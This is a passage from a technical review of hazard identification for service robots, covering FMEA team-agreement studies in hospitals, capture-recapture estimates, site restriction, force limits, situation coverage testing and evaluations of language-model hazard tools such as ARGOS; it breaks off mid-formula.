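For the doctoral thesis *Promoting patient safety using Failure Mode and Effect Analysis (FMEA)*, Shebl (2010) recruited two teams from hospitals in the same English health service trust. Both analysed the use of vancomycin and gentamicin, two antibiotics that can damage the kidneys or hearing if the dose is wrong. Each team included at least one senior doctor, one senior nurse and one senior pharmacist. After a practice session with postgraduate pharmacists, the same leader and facilitator guided both teams under the same ground rules, so that any differences would be due to the method rather than how the meetings were run.

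The teams drew similar maps, with the same basic steps from prescribing to monitoring. Each identified 50 failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. Shebl reports this overlap as 17% of all 100 entries. It is 34% of either team's own list, so each team missed about two-thirds of the failures the other found.

The two groups also disagreed about priorities. Their lists of the five most important failures did not overlap. FMEA multiplies the three scores, each out of ten, into a single risk number, and group one's highest was 168. A hospital that acted on every failure scoring at least 168 would have addressed three failures using group one's scores and 34 using group two's.

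Shebl suggests that team membership explains some of this. People seem to have looked hardest at the parts of the process they knew best. Group one included a laboratory manager and made laboratory analysis a separate step. Group two had four pharmacists, compared with two in group one, and its map included two pharmacy reviews.

Two teams can find similar numbers of failures without finding the same ones. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, two teams analysed how a Sri Lankan teaching hospital dispenses medicines. One found 48 failures and the other found 42. For the step in which the pharmacist hands over the medicine and explains how to take it, the counts were 14 and 6. For writing instructions on ready-packed medicines, they were 5 and 12. Adding the smaller of the two counts for every step shows that the teams could have had at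 most 33 failures in common.

#### Two teams using different methods

*Assessing the validity of prospective hazard analysis methods* (Potts, Anderson and colleagues, 2014) compared two methods at a London service for people taking warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. One team used HFMEA, a version of FMEA designed for healthcare. The other used the Structured What If Technique (SWIFT), a form of brainstorming in which facilitators use guidewords and prompts to ask what would happen if a step went wrong. SWIFT is therefore closer than HFMEA to the guideword methods that engineers apply to robots.

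Each team had three pharmacists, an administrative assistant and a software developer, none of whom had used such methods before. Both teams worked on the same day, with the same task diagram and facilitators. The SWIFT session lasted two hours and the HFMEA session lasted six, including lunch.

Two of the researchers then compared the lists. At first they agreed only moderately on which entries matched, so they added a category for partial matches and settled the remaining cases by discussion. The table shows their results alongside those of the antibiotic study.

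| | Shebl: each FMEA team | Potts and colleagues: SWIFT team | Potts and colleagues: HFMEA team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries on the team's list | 50 | 61 | 72 |
| Also found by the other team | 17 | 17 | 16 |
| Partly found by the other team | Not counted | 11 | 14 |
| Not found by the other team | 33 | 33 | 42 |

(The numbers of matches in the warfarin study differ slightly because one team sometimes split a risk that the other had recorded as a single entry.)

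The teams agreed most on the most concrete step, measuring how quickly the patient's blood clots, where each listed five risks and four matched. For scheduling the next appointment, the SWIFT team listed five risks and the HFMEA team listed 13, with no full matches. The HFMEA team gave its highest rating to 12 risks that it thought needed further work, and the SWIFT team fully identified none of them. Seven of the 12, including recording the wrong dose, had no counterpart on the SWIFT list.

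The comparison can't separate the effect of the method from the effects of the participants and the extra time. But it does cast doubt on participants' impressions as evidence, because nine of the ten thought their workshop had identified the most serious hazards, even though the two workshops largely disagreed about what those were. The same doubt applies to ESHA, since the main evidence for it is that participants found it helpful.

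#### What both teams missed

The service's other records of its risks, including incident investigations, staff interviews and governance board minutes, showed problems that were largely or completely missing from both lists. The most serious was communication with family doctors and other services. Others were the choice and checking of the blood-testing machine, and whether the rooms were suitable for a clinic. Neither team mentioned hygiene or needle injuries, even though the clinic takes blood.

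Potts and colleagues attribute much of this to the task diagram, which covered only what the service directly controlled. The HFMEA team discussed whether patients understood their treatment, but set the subject aside because it didn't fit the structure of the analysis, and it never reached the final list. A used needle in the clinic, like a guide dog near the robot waiter, is predictably there but is left out of the task diagram because it isn't a step in the job.

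### Estimating how many hazards nobody found

Two overlapping lists can also give a rough estimate of how many hazards both teams missed. The technique, capture-recapture, comes from the study of wild animals. Biologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second sample and count how many are marked. If half are, the first catch probably included about half the fish in the lake.

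Suppose that one team finds 40 hazards, another finds 35, and 20 are on both lists. The second team found 20 of the first team's 40, or half. If it also found half of all the hazards, then its 35 hazards are half the total, and the total is 70. In general,

estimated total = (hazards found by A × hazards found by B) / hazards found by both

which here is 40 × 35 / 20 = 70. Together the teams found 40 + 35 − 20 = 55 different hazards, so about 15 remain undiscovered.

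Potts and colleagues used a version of this formula that corrects for small samples, and counted each partial match as half a match. They estimated that the warfarin service had about 190 risks. The two teams had found about 110 of them, leaving around 80 that neither identified. The estimate is loose because there were so few entries. HFMEA found 37% of SWIFT's risks, with a 95% confidence interval of 26% to 49%, which corresponds to a total of between about 150 and 280 risks. For Shebl's antibiotic teams, the simple formula gives about 147 failures, of which the teams had found 83.

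#### Why the estimate is usually too low

The formula works if the teams search independently and all hazards are equally easy to find. But some hazards are much easier to find than others. Almost any team will think of a child running in front of a robot waiter, but few will think of the robot blocking a fire exit.

Suppose a café has 100 hazards. Forty are obvious, and each team has a 90% chance of finding any one of them. The other 60 are obscure, and the chance is 10%. On average, each team will find 36 obvious hazards and 6 obscure ones, or 42 in all. The teams will share about 33, nearly all of them obvious. The formula then gives 42 × 42 / 33, or a total of about 53 hazards. Since the teams have found 51 between them, they would conclude that only two or three were left, but they would have missed 49.

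The error occurs because the large overlap makes both teams look thorough, but it comes almost entirely from hazards that anyone would notice. If both teams have the same chance of finding any given hazard, the formula gives on average about

N / (1 + c²)

where N is the true number of hazards and c measures how unequal they are (the standard deviation of their chances of being found, divided by the average chance). When every hazard is equally easy to find, c is zero and the estimate is right. In the café example c² is about 0.87, so the estimate is little more than half the true number.

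Short sessions probably make this worse, because people mention familiar problems first. *A group‐based hands‐on seminar for teaching failure mode and effects analysis*, which describes a training exercise for a type of radiotherapy, reports that limited discussion time led the groups to record mainly common failures from routine practice. Two such groups might be reassured to find that their lists overlap, even if both lists omit rarer failures.

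The estimate of 190 mostly covers risks within the task diagram that both warfarin teams used, because neither team was likely to list a risk outside it. The needle injuries and the unsuitable rooms would add to that number.

The estimate can also be too high if the two teams use different methods. If one team applied SHARD to the robot waiter and the other applied ESHA, they would look for hazards in different places. Lists of 40 and 35 hazards with only two in common would imply a total of 700, but the overlap would be small mainly because the methods differ. Designers who use the formula should have both teams apply the same method separately, and should treat the result as a rough minimum.

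### How far the hospital results apply to robots

Separate teams very probably produce quite different lists for robots too, though the exact percentages may differ. A standard guideword list could make teams more consistent than FMEA does, because everyone has to consider the same words. But the hospital staff were analysing work they did every day, whereas engineers analysing a care-home robot may never have worked in a care home.

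The percentages also depend on how broadly analysts word their entries. One of the warfarin teams wrote a single entry for a patient who doesn't know about an invitation, while the other wrote two, separated by who sent the invitation. Entries as broad as "the patient falls" would match far more often.

Guiochet's analysis of the MIRAS walker illustrates both problems. The descriptions of the robot's services gave 14 hazards and the diagrams of messages gave 13, with 11 in common. The list looks almost complete because the formula estimates a total of 16.5 hazards and the analysis found 16, but the two searches weren't independent, since one analyst did both using two models of the same services. The hazards are also broad ones, such as collisions and falls.

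Guiochet writes that no single technique can find all the hazards, and that nobody can formally demonstrate that a guideword list is sufficient. He still considers his guidewords sufficient to find all the major hazards, based on three projects. This remains an expert's opinion because it has not been checked against a second team's analysis or a record of accidents.

The obvious remedy is to search more than once. In the worked example of the care-home robot, a second team would add $27,000 to the cost of analysing single features, which is far cheaper than analysing pairs. Few organisations seem to do this, even where mistakes can kill. *Systematic review of prospective hazard analysis in radiation therapy* covers 62 studies, of which 49 used a single method. Hamrikova and colleagues, writing about robots that share a workspace with people, rejected a single universal technique, but they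 combined techniques to cover the different phases of a risk assessment, from identifying risks to evaluating them. Each phase then has a suitable technique, but the search for hazards may still happen only once.

### Checking the lists against real incidents

A stronger test is to compare an analysis with the incidents that are later reported. Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012), in *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, compared the two antibiotic analyses with three years of incident reports from the same hospitals. After they excluded cases outside the scope of the analyses, such as those involving children or dialysis patients, 22 incidents remained. Thirteen were of types the teams had identified. Of the other nine, two involved a prescription for the wrong route into the body, and seven involved doses that patients never received.

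Neither team listed omitted doses, the failure that staff reported most often, although both came close. Shebl's thesis shows that group two's five most important failures included giving the drug at the wrong time and delaying the next dose while waiting for test results. Group one noted that an unclear change to a prescription might leave a patient with no dose, but recorded this as an effect of bad handwriting, not as a separate failure. An analyst who looked only for omitted doses caused by handwriting would miss those with other causes, such as an empty drug cupboard.

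Twenty-two incidents is a small sample, and staff don't report everything that goes wrong, so the comparison can confirm that the teams missed something but not what proportion of all failures they missed. A guideword method might also have done better than the FMEA tested here, because applying "omission", the first word on the SHARD list, to "give the drug" immediately produces the missing failure.

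SHARD would have been less help at the warfarin clinic, where the task diagram had no step for the needle injuries to which analysts could apply "omission" or "late". A survey of the room could have found the needles, since a used needle on a worktop is a small linear object within reach of patients and staff. It would have missed the omitted doses, because they leave nothing in the room to see.

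## Reducing what designers must foresee

Running several analyses side by side finds more hazards, but it adds hours to a search that is already too long for many robots. Designers can also shrink the search by keeping the robot out of difficult places, building it so that it can't hit anyone hard, writing one requirement for many similar objects, or examining a sample of combinations instead of all of them. Each approach relies on an assumption, and designers can miss a hazard if it is wrong.

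### Restricting where the robot works

The Bristol team excluded stairs from their analysis of the robot waiter by assuming a flat, single-storey building. A designer can turn such an assumption into a condition of use, so that customers may run the robot only where there are no stairs. The analysts can then leave out stairs and every combination that includes them.

Removing features reduces the number of large combinations by a greater percentage than the number of small ones. If restrictions remove 15 of the 90 features in the care-home example, the number of features falls by 17%, to 75. Pairs fall by 31%, from 4,005 to 2,775, and triples fall by 43%, from 117,480 to 67,525.

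Most restrictions work only if people enforce them. A care home without stairs needs no further attention, but a baby gate works only if every carer and visitor closes it, even when their hands are full. The robot waiter that Dogramadzi and colleagues designed similarly depends on staff to clean up spills promptly, which they may not have time to do on a busy night.

Written limits need to be specific enough for someone to check. "Use on flat floors" leaves a café owner to decide whether a two-centimetre doorstep counts. "No step higher than one centimetre on any route, and a closed gate across every staircase while the robot is on" gives staff something to inspect each morning. The specific wording also narrows the safety claim the designer has to defend. The robot can check some conditions itself. For example, a floor sensor can stop it at the top of the stairs if someone has left the gate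 open.

The main drawback of restrictions is that they reduce a robot's autonomy. A robot waiter confined to a flat indoor floor can't serve the terrace. Restrictions also limit what tests can show. Dogramadzi and colleagues observed in 2014 that developers were testing personal robots only in mock homes, with most real-world hazards removed. A robot that passes such a test may still fail in a home with toys on the floor.

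Even a closed site can present too many situations to list. In *SCALOFT*, Proma, Hodge and Alexander (2025) studied a drone that surveys an underground mine. They started from an operational domain model, which defines the conditions in which designers intend a system to work safely. Theirs covers airflow, dust, light, methane, machinery, crew, and wall and floor materials. Although few members of the public enter a mine, these categories still produced thousands of combinations, and the team thought simulating them all would often be infeasible.

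### Assessing a single site

Analysts can restrict the environment further by studying one real place. They can walk around it and record what is there instead of guessing what such places usually contain.

*From Safety Standards to Safe Operation with Mobile Robotic Systems Deployment* (Belzile, Wanang-Siyapdjie and colleagues, 2025) does this for the Jackal, a wheeled rover that the construction company Pomerleau planned to use on a building site in Montreal. Belzile and colleagues had presented an earlier version at a workshop in 2021. They found no standard both specific to mobile robots and applicable to many kinds of workplace, so they drew on several. They collected information through a questionnaire, interviews with the people who would be involved with the robot, and site visits with photographs and video.

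They recommended eight steps:

1. Check that the robot complies with the relevant robot safety standards.
2. Introduce it to the workers and supervisors.
3. Present the plan to the local safety regulator.
4. Map the site, and confirm that the ground is flat and where the obstacles are.
5. Identify and rate the risks.
6. Choose measures to reduce them.
7. Try out the measures on site in simulated scenarios.
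8. Check them again while the robot is working, using tests and feedback from workers and experts.

The team listed 20 dangers, rated each one's severity, exposure, probability and avoidability, and combined the four ratings into an index from 1 to 6. Four dangers scored 6: a worker tripping because the robot surprised them, someone crushing the robot, an unexpected component failure, and obstacles on the ground. A collision between the moving robot and a worker scored 5. Analysts who considered only the robot's tasks could easily have missed the danger of a worker tripping in surprise.

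Many of the measures change the site rather than the robot, such as traffic lanes for the rover, a circulation plan for pedestrians, and smoother ground. Quebec's construction safety code already requires a traffic plan to keep vehicles and pedestrians apart, and the team concluded that this plan must include the robot. Site staff then have to keep the lanes clear during construction. Ground that was flat during the survey may have a trench across it a week later, so someone has to repeat the survey. This could conveniently be done during the weekly safety inspections that the team suggested.

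The team estimated that their measures would reduce 18 of the 20 dangers to an index of 1 and the other two to 2. These figures are weak evidence that the measures work. For the danger of confusing the robot's cables, all four ratings are the same before and after the measures, yet the index falls from 4 to 1. The team also described the startled worker's injuries as serious but gave them the rating for minor injuries. The list of dangers is more useful to other designers than the scores.

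Site-specific assessment suits a robot that will spend months in one place, but it is harder to justify for a manufacturer that sells to a thousand cafés. At the $75 an hour assumed in the worked example, sending one engineer to each café for an eight-hour day would cost $600,000. Giving each owner a short survey form would be cheaper, but owners are less likely than engineers to notice what could affect the robot.

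### Limiting the harm a collision can do

Designers don't have to foresee everything the robot might hit if hitting it does little damage. The energy of a moving robot is

E = ½mv²

where m is its mass and v its speed. A 40-kilogram waiter moving at one metre per second has 20 joules of energy. Halving its mass reduces this to 10 joules, and halving its speed instead reduces it to 5. The reduction applies whether the robot hits a chair, a guide dog or a child whom nobody had thought of.

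Belzile and colleagues list four ways for a robot to work safely alongside people, taken from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for collaborative robots. The robot can make a monitored safety stop, let a person guide it by hand, adjust its speed and its distance from people, or limit its power and force. Limiting power and force is especially useful against unforeseen encounters because it still works when the robot's sensors have missed someone.

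The 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main standard for industrial robots, incorporated the requirements of ISO/TS 15066, according to The Robot Report. The consultancy IBF Solutions says the new edition limits both force and pressure. Force limits usually apply to contact over a large area, such as with the side of an arm. Pressure limits matter most for sharp edges, where even a small force can injure someone.

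The standard also distinguishes transient contact, in which the robot pushes someone who can move away, from quasi-static contact, in which it clamps them. A robot waiter that nudges a customer in the middle of the room makes transient contact. If the customer is standing against the bar, the same nudge may clamp them. Designers who rely on contact limits still need to know about the bar, even if they don't need to list everyone who might stand there.

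A café robot's designers can't simply adopt the industrial limits, because ISO (2025) excludes applications open to the public. A tray that would touch an adult's thigh may be level with a toddler's face. The more relevant document is the final draft of the revised service-robot standard, in which ISO bases safety requirements on the conditions for physical contact between people and robots.

Limiting force does not address several other hazards. A bump too weak to leave a bruise can still spill hot coffee on a child, though the Bristol team's lidded cups would help. A stationary robot is dangerous if it blocks a fire exit. A low, slow, quiet robot is also easy to trip over, so Belzile and colleagues suggested fitting the rover with an audible warning or a small flag.

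Limiting a robot's speed and force can create new problems. A slow robot blocks a narrow corridor for longer, and a gripper too weak to hurt a finger may also be too weak to hold a cup. Designers need to check the limits against the robot's tasks, for instance by applying SHARD again after choosing the motor.

### Grouping features by the harm they cause

Many features can cause harm in the same way, so one requirement can cover them all. The care-home list includes spilt water, detergent, spilt food, polished tiles and freshly cleaned floors, all of which can reduce the grip of the robot's wheels. On a level floor, a braking robot needs a distance of about

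d = v² / (2μg)

to stop, where μ is the coefficient of friction between the wheels and the floor, and g is 9.8 metres per second squared. At one metre per second, it stops in about 9 centimetres on a dry floor with μ = 0.6, but needs 51 centimetres on a slippery one with μ = 0.1.

The designers could require the robot to stop within 30 centimetres when the friction coefficient μ is 0.1, which would limit its speed to about 0.77 metres per second. The requirement would also cover a spilled milkshake that nobody had listed, provided μ on the spill was at least 0.1.

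Grouping also reduces the number of combinations. If the analysts could sort the 90 care-home features into 12 groups, they would have 66 pairs and 220 triples to examine. At an hour each, the triples would take 220 team-hours, which even a small company could manage, instead of 117,480.

ESHA's guidewords sort objects by shape, so they are not suitable groups for this purpose. A power cable and the edge of a staircase are both linear obstacles, but the robot may get caught on the cable, whereas it may fall off the edge. The analysts would have to regroup the features after the survey, putting the staircase with holes and open trapdoors, and the cable with other things that can catch a wheel.

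A group is safe to use only if its members are alike in every way that matters. Alexander, Hawkins and Rae (2015), in *Situation coverage*, describe a similar assumption in testing, the "uniformity hypothesis". Testers who treat two situations as equivalent assume that the robot will behave the same way in both, or at least fail in the same way. Marbles reduce grip, as slippery floors do, but they belong in a separate group because they also roll, and a resident walking beside the guide robot may step on one after the robot has stopped safely.

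Objects that cause the same harm may also look different to the robot. Proma and Alexander (2023), in *Systematic Situation Coverage versus Random Situation Coverage for Safety Testing*, imagine two people carrying a large pane of glass down a hallway towards a courier robot. The robot detects the people but mistakes the glass for a gap between them and drives into it. An analyst who grouped the pane with other solid objects would write the correct requirement, "do not hit solid objects", but the robot couldn't meet it because it doesn't recognise the glass as solid.

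Other groups contain members that need opposite responses. A guide robot that stops whenever a person approaches will suit most residents and visitors, but staff hurrying down a corridor with a stretcher need it to move out of the way.

Standards committees have had a similar problem with categories of robots. The first edition of ISO 13482, published in 2014, covered household robots, wearable robots that assist movement, and robots that carry people. In explaining the revision, BSI, the British standards body, notes that each type has its own sources of hazard and that the first edition did not cover them adequately.

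Designers can test a group by asking, for each member, whether the robot will detect it and whether the required response could make matters worse. Checking all 90 features at five minutes each would take 7.5 hours.

### Sampling combinations

Software testers also face more combinations than they can examine. One solution is a pairwise covering array, a small table of tests in which every pair of conditions appears at least once.

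Suppose five things can vary in the café: whether the floor is wet, whether a child is nearby, whether sunlight dazzles the camera, whether a dog is nearby, and whether the drink is hot. There are 2^5 = 32 possible scenes, but the six below include every combination of values for any two of these factors.

| Scene | Floor | Child nearby | Sunlight | Dog nearby | Drink |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | dry | no | normal | no | cold |
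| 2 | wet | yes | normal | yes | cold |
| 3 | wet | no | dazzling | yes | cold |
| 4 | wet | no | normal | no | hot |
| 5 | dry | yes | dazzling | yes | hot |
| 6 | dry | yes | dazzling | no | hot |

Any two columns contain all four combinations. For example, the floor is dry with no child in scene 1, wet with a child in scene 2, wet with no child in scenes 3 and 4, and dry with a child in scenes 5 and 6.

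In the first of the six scenes, every factor takes its ordinary value. Each factor then takes its unusual value in a different set of three of the remaining five scenes. Any two sets of three scenes chosen from five overlap, so any two factors take their unusual values together in at least one scene. Because the sets differ, each unusual value also appears without the other. There are C(5, 3) = 10 such sets, so six scenes are enough for up to ten factors. With ten scenes, each factor takes its unusual value in five of the last nine, which allows for C(9, 5) = 126 factors, more than the 90 features of the care home.

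Ten scenes would take far less time than 4,005 pairs, but nine of them would each contain 50 of the 90 features on average, too many for anyone to reason about at once. In a test, a robot that stops for a child never reaches the wet floor beyond, so the test includes the pair without showing how the robot handles it. Some features also can't occur together, so testers would have to rearrange the scenes to keep them apart. Covering arrays are therefore better suited to testing a few factors than to shortening an ESHA worksheet.

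A pairwise array can also leave out dangerous combinations of three. None of the six café scenes has a wet floor, a child and dazzling sunlight together. Each scene contains ten combinations of three factors, so six scenes can contain at most 60 of the 80 possible combinations. Testers can build an array that covers every triple, but it needs more scenes.

#### Situation coverage

Alexander and colleagues proposed measuring how thorough an autonomous robot's tests are by the range of situations they cover. Software testers more often check whether they have run every part of the program or tested every written requirement. Neither check would necessarily reveal that a delivery robot can't cope with snow if its designers never thought of snow.

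Their worked example is a simulated driverless car. To keep the number of road layouts manageable, they let roads leave a junction in only four directions. Each road is either present or absent, and at least one must be present, which gives 2^4 − 1 = 15 junction shapes. They then chose four kinds of road user: cars, bicycles, heavy goods vehicles and pedestrians. If the car has to meet each road user and each junction shape at least once, there are 15 + 4 = 19 cases to cover. If it has to meet each road user at each shape, there are 15 × 4 = 60. Coverage is the proportion of these cases that the car has met.

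The team recommended ticking a box only when the car has had to respond to the road user at that kind of junction, not whenever both are somewhere on the map. The same rule would suit a robot waiter. Its testers could draw up a grid of places (the doorway, the bar, the space between tables) and encounters (a child, a dog, a spill), and tick "dog in the doorway" only after the robot has had to respond to a dog there.

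Harper and Caleb-Solly see situation coverage as a complement to ESHA. In their work on driverless vehicles, they planned to use the coverage figure to judge how far testing had progressed and when it was complete.

A high coverage figure doesn't mean the tests were good. Alexander and colleagues describe a car that doesn't allow for the length of a heavy goods vehicle, and so turns across a junction before the goods vehicle has cleared it. The fault appears only if the two arrive from particular directions at the right moment, and the boxes don't specify the directions or the timing. "You could tick all sixty boxes without running suitable cases", they write. They recommend using situation coverage alongside other measures.

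#### Whether coverage helps to find faults

Researchers have tested the idea by putting faults into a simulated vehicle and comparing coverage-guided tests with random ones. Hawkins and Alexander ran an early trial, described in *Situation Coverage Testing for a Simulated Autonomous Car* (2019), and Tahir and Alexander ran another in 2022. According to Proma and Alexander, neither trial showed a significant advantage for coverage-guided tests, although they explored more of the possible situations in the same computing time.

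Proma and Alexander suspected that the faults in the 2022 trial had been too easy to find, so they repeated it with subtler ones. The unmodified car's software registered another vehicle when its confidence was at least 70%. The 2022 trial had raised this threshold to 95%, and the new trial raised it to only 80%. Random tests still revealed more failures than coverage-guided tests. The trial used a single T-junction and a car with one camera, and in one set of tests the car failed less often with a fault than without one. The results are therefore noisy, but they do not support the idea that coverage-guided tests find more faults.

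Two more recent papers report similar findings. *Simulation-Based Testing of RCM-Constrained Robotic Software via Task Manifolds* (2026) compared systematic and random tests of robot motion software. The systematic tests reached every cell of a grid of possible inputs, while the random tests missed some cells but recorded slightly more failures. In *Assessing behaviour coverage in a multi-agent system simulation for autonomous vehicle testing* (2025), small numbers of simulated agents that behaved at random achieved high situation coverage because they did something different in each run. Testers can therefore get high coverage from unrealistic behaviour.

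Situation coverage is useful in practice because it shows testers what they haven't tried. If the box for "dog in the doorway" is empty, the robot waiter's testers know which test to run next. But like a covering array, the grid contains only factors that someone has already named.

The mine drone illustrates this limit. Proma and colleagues built their test grid from five factors with two values each: corners, obstacles, closeness to a wall, lighting and the presence of a person. They used HAZOP guidewords to choose three faults, including a three-second delay in detecting people, and their tests exposed all three. They did not compare their method with random testing. Their operational domain model also lists dust and methane, but the grid includes neither, so the drone could score 100% without flying through dust. Similarly, the six café scenes cover every pair of their five factors, but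 none includes a pane of glass. Someone would have to think of the glass and add it, unless software could suggest it.

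## Automated hazard finding before and during operation

Software could flag the pane of glass as a possible hazard while engineers are designing the courier robot, or while the robot is driving down the hallway towards it. Most recent attempts at the design stage use large language models, which are trained on text that describes more hallways, cafés and accidents than any team of engineers will ever see. A model can also check thousands of pairs of features without fatigue, which helps because the number of combinations grows so quickly.

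### How ARGOS turns an instruction into requirements

Chen and colleagues built ARGOS for household robots that take instructions in ordinary language. They thought that language models, left to themselves, rely on familiar associations between words, so that "child" leads to "collision" and little else. ARGOS therefore gives the model physical properties to reason about. It works in four steps:

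1. A parser picks out the main elements of an instruction. "Deliver hot soup while a child is playing" yields "child" and "delivery".
2. A second program compares each element with a set of rules that experts wrote in advance, and attaches the properties of any close match. "Child" brings in sudden sideways movement and unpredictability. "Delivery" brings in a stable load and a soft grip.
3. A language model looks for hazards that arise from one, two or three of these risk factors. For a pair, the prompt demands a hazard that occurs only because both factors are present.
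4. The model turns each hazard into a requirement, using relevant passages of ISO 13482 and a list of the robot's abilities, such as how hard it can brake.

In the soup example, the child darts in front of the robot, the robot makes an emergency stop, and the soup spills and scalds the child, although the robot never touches the child. An analyst who considered only the child would probably have asked for hard braking, which causes this injury.

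ARGOS responds with a requirement that a robot carrying something hot must limit its deceleration and brake in a controlled way. Engineers still have to choose the limit. When a robot brakes steadily with deceleration a, soup in a bowl of radius r rises at the front by about

h = r × a / g

where g is 9.8 metres per second squared. If the bowl has a radius of 8 centimetres and the soup is 2 centimetres below the rim, it spills at about 2.45 metres per second squared. (A sudden stop also makes waves, so the real limit would be lower.) A robot moving at one metre per second and braking at that limit needs 20 centimetres to stop, compared with 9 centimetres at the hardest braking a dry floor allows. A child 15 centimetres away would escape the soup but be hit by the robot.

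The designers could avoid both injuries by limiting the robot to about 0.65 metres per second when it carries soup, or by putting a lid on the bowl. The lid is simpler and works even if the brakes fail, but ARGOS is less likely to suggest a lid because it writes requirements for the robot's functions.

In another example, a robot handles a rose near a balloon. A language model on its own treated the rose as an ordinary obstacle and limited the robot's speed to 0.1 metres per second. ARGOS retrieved the property "thorn" and limited the force of the robot's hand instead, because a thorn can burst a balloon at any speed. This is better reasoning, but even a very small force is enough for a thorn to burst a balloon, so keeping the two apart would be safer still.

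### What the ARGOS scores measure

Chen and colleagues wrote 48 starting scenarios involving vulnerable people, difficult environments and risky objects, and ARGOS expanded them into 365 hazard scenarios. They compared these with scenarios the same language model produced from a plain prompt and from a prompt that made it reason through the physics step by step. Another model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored the scenarios from 1 to 10. Three people with technical backgrounds in safety-critical systems also scored a sample of 108, without knowing which method had produced each one.

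| Average score out of 10 | Plain prompt | Step-by-step prompt | ARGOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physically realistic: people | 6.97 | 7.34 | 7.94 |
| Physically realistic: model judge | 8.88 | 8.84 | 9.46 |
| Reveals rare risks: people | 6.43 | 5.29 | 7.26 |
| Reveals rare risks: model judge | 6.24 | 6.66 | 8.56 |
| Useful for writing requirements: people | 6.49 | 5.46 | 7.34 |
| Useful for writing requirements: model judge | 7.21 | 7.45 | 8.91 |

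ARGOS came first on every measure, but its lead of 0.83 on rare risks is uncertain. The human scores varied widely, with standard deviations of 2.12 for ARGOS and 2.70 for the plain prompt. If the sample contained 36 scenarios from each method, the standard error of the difference is about 0.57, so chance could plausibly explain the lead.

Chen and colleagues found that the model judge overrated scenarios by about 1.5 points. For rare risks, it also rated scenarios from the step-by-step prompt slightly higher than those from the plain prompt, while the human reviewers clearly preferred the plain one. The reviewers found the step-by-step scenarios well organised but repetitive, and called some of them "correct nonsense". For a robot delivering hot water, the step-by-step prompt produced the risk of slipping six times. A manufacturer that let one model write its hazard list and another approve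 it could therefore end up with a long, well-organised list that repeats the same few hazards.

All these scores measure the quality of individual scenarios, not the share of real hazards that ARGOS found. A list of 365 excellent scenarios could still leave out the guide dog. To measure that share, Chen and colleagues would have needed a reference list of hazards, such as one drawn from accident records.

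The starting scenarios also identify part of the hazard for the model. The soup instruction mentions the child, but a real customer would probably just ask for soup. ARGOS is good evidence that a model can work out how a child and a bowl of soup interact once someone has named both, but much weaker evidence that the model would think of the child unprompted.

An ESHA survey could supply the missing features, and the model could then combine them. At one cent per combination, processing all 117,480 triples in the care-home example would cost about $1,200. An engineer who spent one minute reading each result would need almost 2,000 hours, which would cost about $147,000 at $75 an hour. Having the four-person team analyse every triple for an hour would cost $35 million. However, many of the scenarios will be unrealistic, and one minute is not long to judge which ones.

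### Language models on HAZOP and STPA

In a chemical industry study, *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Llama and Gemini the same piping diagram and instructions, then compared their worksheets with an expert's. All four models scored above 86% for similarity to the expert's worksheet, but only 19% to 37% of their scenarios were valid.

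The similarity score is an F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the output matches the reference) with recall (how much of the reference appears in the output):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

HAZOP worksheets use a small, repetitive vocabulary, so a scenario with the wrong pump as its cause can closely resemble one with the right pump. A high score here therefore doesn't mean that the models found 86% of the expert's hazards. The validity figures are more useful to an engineer. Gemini wrote the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. If 19% to 37% of them are valid, an engineer keeps 6 to 13 per worksheet and has to recognise and discard the rest.

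The models also produced mostly procedural safeguards. For the care-home staircase, that would mean telling residents to watch out for the edge instead of fitting a floor sensor. Procedures are easy to write for any hazard without understanding the machine, which may be why the models produced so many of them.

Other tests also found the models' output useful but unreliable. In *Large language models powered system safety assessment*, Kaya, Bovell and Sujan (2025) had ChatGPT and Gemini carry out, on their own, both STPA and a method that studies how everyday variations in a system's functions affect one another. Both models' analyses had weaknesses, though ChatGPT's analyses were generally more comprehensive. In *The Competence Shadow*, Siddique (2026) reviews earlier work, including a 2023 test by Diemert and Weber in which 64% of a model's responses contained useful information, and a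 2024 test in which experts had to correct about half of the unsafe control actions that ChatGPT produced. Siddique also reports that *From hallucinations to hazards* (2026), a benchmark in the journal Safety Science, found that results varied considerably between categories of hazard.

Many of these tests used models that newer ones now outperform. Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026), in *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, give some idea of how much the choice of model matters. They built an STPA tool and had it analyse its own design for dangers such as an invented safety standard or a missing record of what the model had done. They then checked the results against 29 principles for such tools.

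| Principles recovered | Stronger pair of models | Weaker pair of models |
|---|---|---|
| For the content of an analysis | 18 of 21 (86%) | 12 of 21 (57%) |
| For governing the tool | 8 of 8 (100%) | 3 of 8 (38%) |

These figures measure recall of principles, not of hazards to people in a café. The tool's instructions also contained the principles, so the result partly measures how well the models applied principles they were given. The gap between the two pairs still suggests that older models' low scores are a poor guide to what a current model can do.

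Tetteh and colleagues also used ordinary software to keep the analysis systematic. For every command a controller can give, their program creates a slot for each of the four ways the command can be unsafe. The model must fill each slot or explain why it doesn't apply, so it can't skip the case where the robot waiter's command to drive away comes too late. However, the model itself listed the controllers and commands, and the program makes no slots for any the model left out.

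Counting the hazards a model missed is also hard, because two lists can describe the same hazard in different words. When the tool matched entries by their labels, two models that used different names for the same controllers appeared to disagree completely. Matching by meaning instead of shared words raised the agreement by 43 to 61 percentage points for most kinds of entry. Any recall figure for hazards will therefore depend heavily on how researchers define a match.

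### Whether a machine's list narrows what people look for

Since models still make mistakes, manufacturers will usually want an engineer to check the list. Siddique argues that this arrangement can cause engineers to miss hazards. An engineer who reads a plausible machine-made list before thinking independently may look only for the kinds of hazard already on it. If the list for a robot that helps elderly people at home is mostly collisions and mechanical failures, it might draw the engineer's attention away from how someone with dementia would react to the robot.

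Siddique uses the term "competence shadow" for the way a machine-generated list narrows an engineer's search for hazards, and attributes it to four effects. The list limits what seems relevant. Checking its entries takes time that the engineer could have spent looking for other hazards. The engineer is less confident about a hazard that isn't on the list. Managers who see a list appear in minutes cut the time for the whole analysis.

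The argument comes with a simple model. Suppose the machine finds a share m of all hazards, and an engineer working alone would find a share h. If the engineer reviews the machine's list, together they find

share found = m + (1 − m) × s × t × h

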